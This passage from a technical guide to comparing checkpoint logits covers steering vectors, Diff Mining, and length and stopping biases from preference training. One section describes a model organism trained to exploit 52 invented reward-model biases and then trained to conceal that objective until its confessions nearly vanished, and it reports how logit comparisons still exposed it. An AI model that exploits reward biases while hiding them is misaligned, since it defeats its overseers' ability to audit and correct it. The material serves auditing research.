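Multiplying a change in the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W$ gives a score for every token. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same multiplication to vectors from earlier in the network, as if no layers remained. Lee and colleagues used it to track the probability of one swear word through the layers of GPT-2, on 295 prompts that had led the model to produce it. The feed-forward layers raised the word's probability the most, and after DPO they raised it far less. At the last layer, the calculation is exact once the final normalization is applied. At earlier layers it is an approximation, because the remaining layers can change the vector's effect on the output.

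Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether the tokens in such a readout explain a change in behaviour. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained one steering vector at a time by reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a program checking the answers. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the hidden state at a chosen layer, at every position. Because the unembedding matrix did not change, the whole logit difference came from the hidden-state term.

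In Qwen, the vector at the last layer raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. This was about half the gain from training all the model's weights, which raised accuracy to 43.8%. When the researchers multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, the top token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The top ten also included "_to", ".To" and "-to". These would be strange ways to begin an answer, and they presumably ranked highly because their rows in the matrix resemble the row for "To".

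The researchers then compared next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 prompts. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first generated token. To test whether this explained the better scores, they removed the vector and added "To" after each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. Few readouts have such direct evidence that the top token matters. The program rewarded only correct answers, so "To", like "Sure" in the earlier example, became more likely because of what tended to follow it.

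The results for Llama were weaker. The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, compared with 26.4% for full training. Its top tokens were "final" (cosine similarity 0.12) and "Step" (0.11). On real prompts, however, the vector mainly raised the probability of "Step", again at the start of the answer. Adding "Step" to the prompts improved accuracy. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding the word even worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also affects every later position.

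The difference between "final" and "Step" is a good reason to look at probabilities on real prompts as well as the direction of a vector. Raising a token's logit has little effect on its probability if the token was already almost impossible, and few answers begin with "final". The readout from the vector also left out the final normalization, whose learned weights can change the order of the tokens. In a second experiment with different maths problems, the last-layer vectors again favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

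The readout explains less one layer earlier. Qwen's vector at the second-to-last layer raised accuracy to 36.9%, but much of the extra gain disappeared when the researchers sent the vector straight to the output, skipping the last layer. The last layer's feed-forward part was turning the vector into changes that depended on the context. In different places, it increased the probability of "To", words such as "calculations", and the symbols that begin new lines and comments in Python code.

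The study also gives some support for subtracting hidden states from two checkpoints, because it shows that directions in the hidden state keep some, but not all, of their meaning through further training. Across three model families and sizes, steering vectors trained on a base model gave the instruction-tuned version 55–94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model only 28–38% of the improvement it got from its own.

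### Directions that work but don't read as words

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found that the steering vectors with the clearest token readouts were not the most effective. They trained models by reinforcement learning on maths, science, code and instruction following, again using programs to check the responses. They then froze the original models and trained steering vectors to make them imitate the reinforcement-trained models. One vector at each of several layers recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

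To see how clearly each vector pointed to particular tokens, they normalized it, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and turned the result into probabilities. They measured the spread of these probabilities on a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally likely. Random vectors averaged 0.95. Vectors from the early and middle layers worked well, but they scored about the same as random vectors, and their top tokens were unrelated word fragments and symbols. From about layer 26, the probabilities became more concentrated and words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" appeared at the top, but the vectors were less effective.

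A likely reason is that "Wait" helps only in some places, while a fixed vector adds the same push everywhere. When the researchers let the strength of the late-layer vectors depend on the hidden state at each position, the vectors performed better. A vector in a middle layer doesn't need this, because later layers can adapt its effect to the context.

Training may therefore have affected particular tokens even if a result in the middle of the network is unreadable. It is better to let the remaining layers run and examine the change at the end. Sinii and colleagues' results in Qwen support this. Vectors trained at different layers had little in common, but those from every layer except the last produced similar average changes in the final hidden state, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

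Keeping only the directions in which the hidden states vary most would also be a mistake, because it would lose most of the change from preference training. Cai and colleagues found that only 1–2% of the steering vectors' squared length lay in the top tenth of these directions, compared with the 10% expected for a random vector.

Both steering studies used verifiable rewards rather than a reward model. A reward model that overvalues lists acts more directly on the surface of the text than a program that checks answers, so its effects might be easier to read, but these experiments didn't test that. *HeadEdit* (2026) offers some evidence from preference training. Its method corrects a model's behaviour along a small set of directions in the final hidden state, which a frozen unembedding matrix maps to logits. These directions accounted for only 6.9% of the change in logits that DPO produced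 in a Qwen model and 11.8% in a Gemma model. A readout based on a few chosen directions can therefore miss most of what preference training did.

### Which comparison to make

When both checkpoints are available, it is best to compare their output logits on the same text, preferably as log ratios. The logits include all three terms, and the comparison works whether or not the two models' hidden states share coordinates. The text should include the beginnings of answers to real prompts, not only random web pages like those in *Diff Mining*, because a change like the one Sinii and colleagues found could be nearly invisible on a web page.

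| Access | What to compare | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Both full checkpoints | Output logits, as log ratios | Doesn't show which layers caused the change |
| Reference model and an adapter that leaves the output layer frozen | Final hidden states, multiplied by the shared matrix | Requires access to the models' internal values |
| A service that returns log probabilities for both models | Log ratios for the tokens it returns | Misses tokens outside the returned list |
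| Saved weights, but no means of running the models | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Misses everything that happens through the hidden state |

When the output layer is frozen, comparing hidden states gives exactly the same logit differences and takes less storage, because each position needs a few thousand numbers instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. It is best to keep the positions separate, because an average would dilute a change concentrated in a few of them. Verma compared a model's log probabilities on 2,048 tokens of maths solutions before and after reinforcement learning, and the 5% of tokens where the original model was least certain accounted for half of the total change.

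## Running the logit comparison, with a worked case

Comparing output logits requires choosing an earlier checkpoint, the texts to run through both models, the positions to record, a score for each token, and a way to pool the scores into one list. *Diff Mining*, by Kocher and colleagues, gives defaults for most of these choices. But they designed the method to find the subject of fine-tuning, so some of the defaults need changing to find what a reward model rewarded.

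### The earlier checkpoint

The earlier checkpoint should be the reference model. Many companies release only a base model and a finished chat model, and supervised fine-tuning can easily account for most of the difference between them. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, measures how far training moved the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B at each position in solutions to competition maths problems. Two models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. One gave nearly the same probabilities as the base model at more than 83% of positions, and the other did so at more than 98%. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning differed from the base model at far more positions, spread over the whole response.

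Supervised fine-tuning also leaves traces that someone could mistake for a reward model's preferences. Kocher and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Its top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which probably came from the style of that reasoning, so they aren't evidence of a reward model that favours hesitation.

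Some developers publish a model's checkpoints from both before and after preference training. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, used a supervised checkpoint of Llama 3 8B and the model trained from it with DPO. With any pair, it is sensible to run both models with the same chat template and numerical precision, since a mismatch in either would also change the logits.

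### The texts

Kocher and colleagues take their random web pages from FineWeb, a large public collection, so neither model influences which contexts appear. But a model that has learned to answer in lists may make the same predictions in the middle of a news article as it did before preference training, so the texts should also include chat prompts with responses.

The results depend on which model wrote the responses. *Sparse but Critical* uses responses from the trained model, which makes sense if the aim is to find where the original model would have had to choose differently. But these responses mostly contain situations that training made common. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, found that the log ratios of the tokens in the text had a long positive tail when the trained model wrote the responses and a long negative tail when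 the original model did. An average over those tokens therefore partly reflects which model wrote them.

Ranking the whole vocabulary at each position avoids most of this problem, because the ranking doesn't depend on which token came next. The contexts still depend on which model wrote the response. A simple precaution is to collect responses from both models to the same prompts, run both models over all of them, and keep a separate list for each model's responses.

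### The positions

*Diff Mining* records the first 30 tokens of each web page. The start of a chat response is also a good place to look. Qi and colleagues took 1,000 instructions, measured the KL divergence of their DPO model from the supervised checkpoint at each token of the response, and found that it was highest in the early tokens and fell sharply as the response went on. Once the DPO model has written an opening, the supervised checkpoint tends to continue it much as the DPO model would.

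They attribute this to the preference data, in which the opening of a response often reveals whether the judge chose it. To test this, they trained reward models on shortened responses. On one dataset, a reward model trained on full responses scored 75.9% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better response. Training on the first half of each response gave the same score, the first 40% gave 76.4%, and the first quarter gave 69.9%. The results for DPO were similar. Training on full responses raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, training on first halves raised it to 25.2%, and training on first quarters did not help.

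Recording only the opening would miss some changes. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that average changes are largest at the start of responses, but it finds a smaller rise near the end, which the researchers link to answer formatting and the decision to stop. In individual responses, large changes occurred at scattered points throughout. A reasonable plan is to record the first 30 tokens, the last 30 including the stop token, and a sample from the middle, with a separate list for each. The first token is worth listing separately, because an opening such as "Sure" may change a great deal there and hardly at all elsewhere.

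### A score with a sign

A token's score at each position is its log ratio, whose sign shows whether training made the token more or less likely. Some other common measures have no sign. KL divergence doesn't show which tokens gained, and entropy measures only how uncertain one model is.

Huang, Meng and colleagues tested whether the sign of the log ratio helps. They compared three pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using problems from the AIME 2024 maths competition. The distributions of KL divergence and entropy looked almost the same on the original model's responses as on the trained model's, and only the log ratios separated the two sets of responses.

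They then had the original model write solutions while replacing some of its tokens with tokens sampled from the trained model. They compared three rules for choosing which tokens to replace:

- tokens at positions where the original model was uncertain (high entropy)
- tokens at positions where the two models disagreed (high KL divergence)
- tokens that training had made much less likely (strongly negative log ratio)

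With any of these rules, replacing between 5% and 30% of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. The log-ratio rule needed the fewest replacements, around 10%. Replacing tokens at random improved accuracy much more slowly.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards log ratios. The log-ratio rule uses the token that the original model has just sampled, so it leaves that token alone if training made it more likely. The KL rule uses only the position, so it also replaces tokens that needed no correction. The result is still relevant because a readout also needs this information about individual tokens.

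Another experiment suggests that shifting token probabilities in the direction of the log ratios can improve accuracy. At positions where one of the trained models had sampled a token that training had made less likely, the researchers added a tenth of each candidate token's log ratio to its log probability and sampled again. Doing this for 5.2% of tokens raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%. All of these models learned from a program that checked answers, so the experiments don't show how well log ratios reflect a reward model's preferences.

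The largest log ratios tend to belong to rare tokens. Huang, Meng and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest log ratios had low probabilities both before and after training. The token from earlier that rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 has a log ratio of 4.6. The toy model's hyphen has a log ratio of only 0.65, but its rise to a probability of 0.47 changed the output far more.

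Multiplying each log ratio by the token's probability after training corrects for this. The product is 0.005 for the rare token and 0.30 for the hyphen. The products for the whole vocabulary sum to the KL divergence at that position, so each one measures a token's contribution to the change. Plain log ratios are better for finding faint effects, and weighted ones are better for explaining what a reader would notice. Calculating both takes almost no extra computation.

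The weighted version may matter more for preference training. *Sparse but Critical* looks at positions where reinforcement learning substantially changed the probabilities. At those positions, the trained model's most likely token was already among the original model's top three in more than 80% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. Most visible changes were therefore among tokens that were already plausible, and a ranking of raw log ratios over 100,000 tokens could easily place them far down the list.

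### Pooling by counting

*Diff Mining* pools the scores by counting. In each context, it finds the K tokens whose logits rose the most. It then counts how many contexts each token appeared in:

$$s(v) = \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\big[v \in \mathrm{Top}_K(c)\big],$$

where $v$ is a token, $c$ runs over the contexts, and the bracket is 1 if $v$ is among the top K in that context and 0 otherwise. The tokens with the highest counts form the readout.

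Here is an invented example with five tokens, three contexts and K = 2. The numbers are logit differences:

| Token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Average | Times in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.07 | 3 |
| "Sure" | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Rare word fragment | −0.2 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 1.77 | 1 |
| "The" | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Stop token | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.43 | 0 |

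The hyphen ranks first by count because it rose moderately everywhere, whereas an average would rank the word fragment first because of one enormous jump. Kocher and colleagues found that averages and medians gave noisy or empty results on their test models. The count is also unaffected by the arbitrary constant in the logits.

They also describe a variant that counts every context in which a token's logit rose at all. In a model trained on documents about cake baking, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, and the logit for "Applied", a less relevant token, rose in 20,179. The constant does affect this variant, so log ratios are safer.

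Neither rule lists the tokens that became less likely. Kocher and colleagues mentioned suppressed tokens in an earlier abstract, but their published lists contain only tokens that rose. For preference training, one should also make a second list by counting the K tokens that fell the most. In the invented example, the stop token fell in every context, so it would appear only on the second list.

Counting also hides the context. *Sparse but Critical* notes that "the" was among the most frequent words at positions with large changes, even though most occurrences of "the" showed hardly any change. For each token near the top of a readout, it helps to read a few dozen of the contexts in which it rose.

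### Separating several changes

Preference training may change several things at once, such as the use of lists and the wording of refusals, and a single list of tokens would mix these changes together. *Diff Mining* has a second pooling method to separate them, non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts.

The method begins with a table $M$ that has a row for each context and a column for each token. It keeps the K largest positive logit differences in each row and sets everything else to zero. Suppose three contexts give:

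| | Hyphen | Asterisks | "Sorry" | "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Context 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Context 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two patterns are enough to rebuild this table. A formatting pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) appears at strength 1 in the first context and strength 2 in the second. A refusal pattern (0, 0, 1, 1) appears at strength 3 in the third. In matrix form, $M \approx WH$, where $H$ contains the patterns, called topics, and $W$ contains their strengths in each context. Real data fit only approximately, and the algorithm adjusts $W$ and $H$ in turn to reduce the squared error, keeping every entry at zero or above. The analyst chooses the number of topics. Log ratios are preferable here too, because the factorization uses the sizes of the differences.

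Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model trained on two sets of false claims, one about baking cakes and one about comments in Python code. They asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words, with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, like the headings in the training documents. The last two grouped tokens by their form, such as lower-case word endings. The method separated the two subjects, but the other three topics reflected how the text looked. Topics like these could be the interesting ones for someone looking for formatting biases.

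### Defaults and cost

Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and K = 100, which gives 30,000 contexts per model. When they varied each setting on the cake model, the results were good with at least a few hundred texts, about 10 positions per text and K = 100. These thresholds may be too low for preference training. Detecting a bias that appears only in recipes would take a few hundred recipe prompts, however many other texts are included.

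The comparison takes little compute. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so 30,000 tokens take about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations with a 70-billion-parameter model, and twice that for a pair. Hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for one data-centre GPU, would run both models in about 21 seconds. Loading the models takes longer, since each has about 140 GB of weights at 16-bit precision. If the trained model consists of adapters added to the reference model, one copy of the reference weights is enough for both.

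With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, saving every logit would take about 8 GB per model, but the top 100 differences per context fit in a few tens of megabytes. Using 1,000 chat prompts as well, with a 500-token response from each model, would add a million tokens. Scoring them with both models would take about 12 minutes at the same rate, plus the time to generate the responses. Most of the effort goes into reading the lists and deciding what they mean.

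### Diluted training data

A model trained only on cake documents is an easy case. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed a method for reading tokens from the average change in a model's hidden states on unrelated text. They warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces, and that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data can remove them. Preference data usually covers thousands of subjects, so it is more like the mixed data than the narrow data.

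Kocher and colleagues therefore repeated the cake experiment on Qwen3 1.7B with different amounts of pretraining text mixed in, from none to twice the amount of cake documents. They compared *Diff Mining* with the activation method in two ways. One language model judged what share of the selected tokens was relevant to the training subject. An investigator model received the tokens, questioned both models and wrote a hypothesis, which a grader scored from 1 to 5. *Diff Mining* did better on both measures at every mixture.

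This is good evidence that counting logit differences can detect a fairly faint subject, though a third of the data in the most diluted mixture was still about cakes. The researchers removed common function words before judging relevance, and told the judge not to count punctuation, line breaks or simple numbers unless the description of the training made them relevant. This filtering is sensible when the subject is cakes, but for a reward model that overvalues lists, it could remove the hyphens, digits and line breaks that reveal the bias. Anyone who reuses the method on preference training should inspect the unfiltered list.

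In many cases, diluting the training data with pretraining text also raised the logits of pornographic tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that instruction training had suppressed these tokens and that further training on web text partly undid the suppression. A token's logit can therefore rise because later training weakened the effect of earlier training, even if the later training wasn't meant to encourage that token.

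### A model with 52 planted beliefs

The test closest to the question about reward models began at Anthropic, where researchers trained a model to exploit invented biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover its objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, public version of the model, built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

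They trained it in three stages. First, they fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. One is the preference for chocolate in recipes, and another is a penalty for Kotlin code that uses nullable types, which mark values that may be missing.

The second stage was DPO. The researchers sampled six responses to each ordinary chat prompt, four of them with instructions to exploit the biases. Another language model counted how many of the relevant biases each response had applied. The two responses with the highest counts were labeled chosen, and the two with the lowest were labeled rejected. The researchers held out five biases by removing every example in which any of the five was relevant. After this stage, the model exploited biases more often, including the five held-out ones.

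Finally, they used DPO again to train the model to conceal all this. Automated questioning had drawn confessions from the earlier versions, but after this training the confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner had been given the secret.

Kocher and colleagues applied *Diff Mining* to the result. Questioning the model no longer worked, but the readout still contained many tokens related to the planted beliefs. These are some of them, with the share of contexts in which each was among the most raised:

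| Token | Share of contexts | What reward models supposedly do |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | (the theme of all the documents) |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Penalize nullable types in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | Prefer chocolate in recipes |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | Prefer an atomic number after each chemical element |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | Prefer numbers with a decimal place |
| "Swift" | 8.9% | Prefer a risky shortcut in Swift code |
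| "Hindi" | 7.7% | Penalize English loanwords in Hindi |

The published list for web text has 52 tokens, which happens to be the number of planted beliefs too. Eight of the tokens are variants of "AI", and 25 match the subjects of 14 of the 52 beliefs (27%). The version of the comparison that counts every rise produced tokens for four more beliefs, including one about HTML and one about units of measurement.

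The comparison found other beliefs when run on other texts. On a multilingual collection, "color" was the top token and words such as "verde" and "violet" also ranked highly, which matches a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish responses. On school maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a preference for stating probabilities as odds. Altogether, the lists cover about 19 of the 52 beliefs, consistent with Kocher and colleagues' figure of at least a third.

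This result is useful to an auditor who has no prior information. It also depends heavily on the choice of texts, since the Spanish belief would have been easy to miss with English web pages alone.

### From a subject to a preference

The planted belief about Kotlin concerns a penalty for one feature of Kotlin code. A reader can't tell this from seeing "Kotlin" near the top of the list, and might conclude instead that reward models give Kotlin higher scores. The same is true of "JavaScript", where the supposed penalty is for semicolons, and of "Hindi".

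Besides leaving the direction of a preference unclear, the tokens often don't identify the preferred feature. Of the 14 beliefs that the web-text list points to, only four produced a token for the feature itself: chocolate, decimals, atomic numbers and populations of countries. For the other ten, the tokens identify only the setting, such as a programming language, poetry or maths. To get from "Swift" to the belief, an auditor would have to give the model Swift problems and study the code it writes.

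Training against a real reward model with these biases would probably produce a different readout. If the reward model penalized nullable types in Kotlin, the language model would learn to write fewer of the question marks that signal them in Kotlin code. There would be no particular reason for the word "Kotlin" to become more likely. Kotlin code hardly ever appears on random web pages, so the default procedure would almost certainly miss the change. Chocolate would be easier to detect, because a model rewarded for adding it to recipes would have to write the word.

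The tokens in the published lists more likely came from the documents than from the preference pairs. The learning rate was 40 times higher in the document stage than in the DPO stages. The "AI" tokens also support this explanation, since the preference pairs began from ordinary chat prompts. The Spanish colour belief was one of five the researchers kept out of the DPO data, so no pair was chosen for its colour words. DPO may have made those words more likely indirectly, since the model also became more likely to exploit the held-out biases.

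Another clue is the word "push", which ranked ninth on the maths problems. The description of the decimal bias includes the example "Do 15.0 push-ups", and the documents may well have repeated it.

The released model allows a better test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a separate adapter at each stage, so one can load the model from just before and just after the main DPO stage and compare only those two versions. The rule that scored the pairs is public, and it favoured responses that applied the biases. Running that comparison on recipe prompts and Kotlin problems, as well as web pages, would show whether the method can recover known preferences from preference training.

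### Counting the false positives

Kocher and colleagues report how many planted beliefs the tokens match, but no false-positive rate. On the web-text list, 19 of the 52 tokens are neither variants of "AI" nor clear matches for a belief. Most are digits and function words. Some of the digits could be connected to the decimal bias, but it's hard to see what "and" or "with" would indicate.

These words are hard to rule out by their counts alone. With K = 100 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would appear in about 0.08% of contexts. "And" appeared in 7.2%, some 90 times as often. "Copper", which matches the belief about chemical elements, also appeared in 7.2%. Someone without the list of planted beliefs would have to rely on their own judgement to decide that "copper" was a clue and "and" was not. Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models with hidden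 behaviours, reports that automated auditors can struggle to separate signal from noise, and lists this among the reasons why they may fail to benefit from a tool.

Tokens can also easily match known answers by chance. The 52 beliefs cover subjects including programming, languages, food, chemistry, health and travel, so many ordinary nouns would match at least one. "Tech" counts as a match for a belief that reward models like responses urging people to follow technological progress. A fair test would mix the 52 real beliefs with 52 decoys on similar subjects, and ask someone who doesn't know which are which to match the tokens to them. The number of decoys they match would give an estimate of the false-positive rate.

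The comparison itself also needs a control. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* proposes a basic one for automated investigators, that they should find no differences between identical models. This control is less informative for a token readout, because a rule that takes the top 100 tokens will return 100 tokens even when the logit differences are zero apart from rounding errors. One should at least check the sizes of the differences before reading the list.

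A stronger control for DPO is to train a second copy of the reference model on the same pairs, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped at random in half of them. This keeps the prompts, responses and training settings but removes the preference. If a token rises just as much in the control, the rise is probably a side effect of training on that text. If hyphens rise only in the model trained on the real labels, the preferences are a much more likely cause.

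## Testing for length, formatting and stopping

Someone who already suspects a particular bias can run a more precise test than reading a ranked list, by deciding in advance which tokens the bias should affect, and where in a response, and measuring those directly.

### Length in reward models

The best-known evidence of a length bias comes from older models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Responses grew longer in all three cases, with the largest increase in answers to web questions, from an average of 100 tokens to 230.

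To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared the starting and trained models within each band. At similar lengths, only 2% of the gain remained for web questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On web questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward model.

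The reward models had a much stronger length bias than their training data. Judges preferred the longer web answer in only 56% of pairs. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72.

Recent reward models vary more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. It reports that models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally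 often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short correct answers and much better with the padded ones. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A test for length bias should therefore look for a preference for shorter responses as well as for longer ones.

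No token stands for length. A response can get longer because the model is less likely to stop, because it writes longer sentences, or because it more often starts something that needs more text. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives some idea of which tokens start such text. Its method learns a fixed adjustment to each token's logit. When the aim was shorter answers, it lowered the logits of 4,023 tokens, including the hash marks that open a Markdown heading, long runs of spaces, and words such as "Explanation" and "Solution" that begin a new section. If preference training makes tokens like these more likely and the stop token less likely, a preference for length is a likely cause.

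Developers who know about a length bias often subtract a length penalty from the reward, but this can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a current reward model, with and without such a penalty. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. A test for length alone would have missed this, so tracking hedges such as "perhaps" and "not sure" is also useful. Training could plausibly reduce hedging, because all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that admitted uncertainty.

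### Why DPO can lengthen responses

Responses can also get longer in training without a reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia models with DPO on two sets of human preferences. Chosen responses averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in the dialogue data, and 38 and 35 in the summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long, and in dialogue most of that increase came in the first tenth of a pass through the data. A smaller β made the answers even longer.

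Park and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which compares implicit rewards only for responses in the preference pairs and so never corrects the implicit reward of a much longer response. Length had little or no relation to implicit reward on responses from the data, but it explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on responses that the trained models wrote.

Some of that correlation would probably appear even if training had not favoured length. The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, and *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a sum of positive token rewards favours longer sequences. When the trained model wrote the text, the expected log ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Long responses therefore tend to get a high implicit reward whatever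 the preference data contained. Comparing long and short responses that neither model wrote would avoid this problem.

DPO can lengthen or shorten responses. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), responses grew by 110 tokens under DPO and 75 under PPO. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened answers to a set of difficult prompts from 1,254 tokens to 921 with one starting model, and from 580 to 533 with another.

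Whether DPO makes responses longer or shorter depends on the data, the starting model and the settings, so someone with the checkpoints from before and after training has to measure it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that standard DPO penalizes long responses because every extra token lowers a response's log probability. Most of this effect cancels, however, because DPO subtracts the reference model's log probability for the same response, which also falls with length.

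### Do reward models care how a response ends?

A reward model may favour certain endings as well as certain lengths. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows the scores that one reward model gave to answers about the capital of Italy. The plain answer "Rome" scored highest. When the answer went on to say, correctly, that Rome is also called the Eternal City, the score fell and then only partly recovered. Training against such a model should make the stop token more likely as soon as the answer is complete. This example covers only one question and one reward model, which its developers had specially trained to score partial responses consistently.

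Reward models also need a signal that marks where a response ends. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early design that reads the score from a special token at the end of the text. Adding this token made the model's preferences more accurate. The researchers suggest this is partly because a word or two at the end can reverse a statement's meaning.

In ordinary preference data, however, endings seem to matter little. Qi and colleagues found that reward models can do about as well without the second half of each response. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), an older reward model's scores for partial responses predicted its final scores better as the responses got longer, although the test used only 50 prompts.

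Language models used as judges can also fail to penalize a missing ending in some of their scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares the scores that five judges gave to 35 truncated responses and 365 complete ones from a dental hygiene coach. All five gave the truncated responses lower marks for following instructions. But one judge's marks for correctness hardly differed (0.936 against 0.935), and another gave truncated responses slightly higher marks for completeness (0.807 against 0.781). The sample is small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, developers who use judges like these to label preference pairs could teach a model that an unfinished answer is acceptable.

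### A small change in stopping

Suppose a model has a 0.10 probability of ending its response after each sentence, so its responses average 10 sentences. If training lowers the probability to 0.08, the average rises to 1/0.08, or 12.5 sentences. Responses are 25% longer, but the stop token's log ratio at each sentence end is only log(0.08/0.10), or −0.22.

A list of the largest changes would miss this because *Diff Mining* lists only tokens that rose, most positions are not sentence ends, and many unimportant tokens change by more than 0.22. Weighting by probability would not help much, because the KL divergence at each sentence end is about 0.002, compared with 0.12 in the toy example where the hyphen's logit rose by one.

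The formula for the optimum shows how little reward is needed to cause such a change. Suppose the reward model gives $c$ extra points for each sentence and is otherwise indifferent. Each additional sentence then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{c/\beta}$, relative to the reference model. If the reference model stops with probability $p$ after each sentence, the trained model stops with a probability $p'$ that satisfies

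$$1 - p' = (1 - p)\, e^{c/\beta}.$$

With $p$ at 0.10 and β at 0.1, this gives:

| Reward per sentence | Chance of stopping | Stop token's log ratio | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.0022 | 0.08 | −0.22 | 12.5 |
| 0.0054 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 20 |
| 0.0085 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 50 |

An extra reward of 0.002 points per sentence makes responses a quarter longer, and less than 0.01 points makes them five times as long. Above about 0.0105 points, the optimal model would never stop. Real models don't have a fixed chance of stopping, and training ends before they reach the optimum. But the calculation shows how a slight preference for length could double the length of responses, even though the stop token's log ratio stays modest.

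### Measuring the chance of stopping

The stop token needs a separate measurement at places where a response could plausibly end. One way is to mark the ends of sentences, paragraphs and list items in responses from both models, then record each model's probability of stopping there. Averaging over the whole response would dilute the change, because most positions are in the middle of sentences, where both models give the stop token almost no probability.

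Measuring only the stop token can miss part of the change in response length, because many vocabularies have a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line. Once the model writes this combined token, it has already committed to continuing before the stop token is measured. Suppose the reference model ends half its sentences with a plain full stop and half with the combined token, and stops after 20% of the plain ones. It then stops after 10% of all sentences. If training lowers the share of plain full stops to 40% and changes nothing else, the model stops after 8% of sentences, and the average response grows from 10 sentences to 12.5. The stop token's log ratio after every plain full stop is still zero. The measurement should therefore begin one token earlier and include the choice between the two kinds of full stop.

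A simple check is to sample responses and count their sentences. In the example, with 300 responses from each model, the difference of 2.5 sentences would be nearly three times its standard error. If responses get longer but the chance of stopping after a sentence doesn't change, the sentences may be longer.

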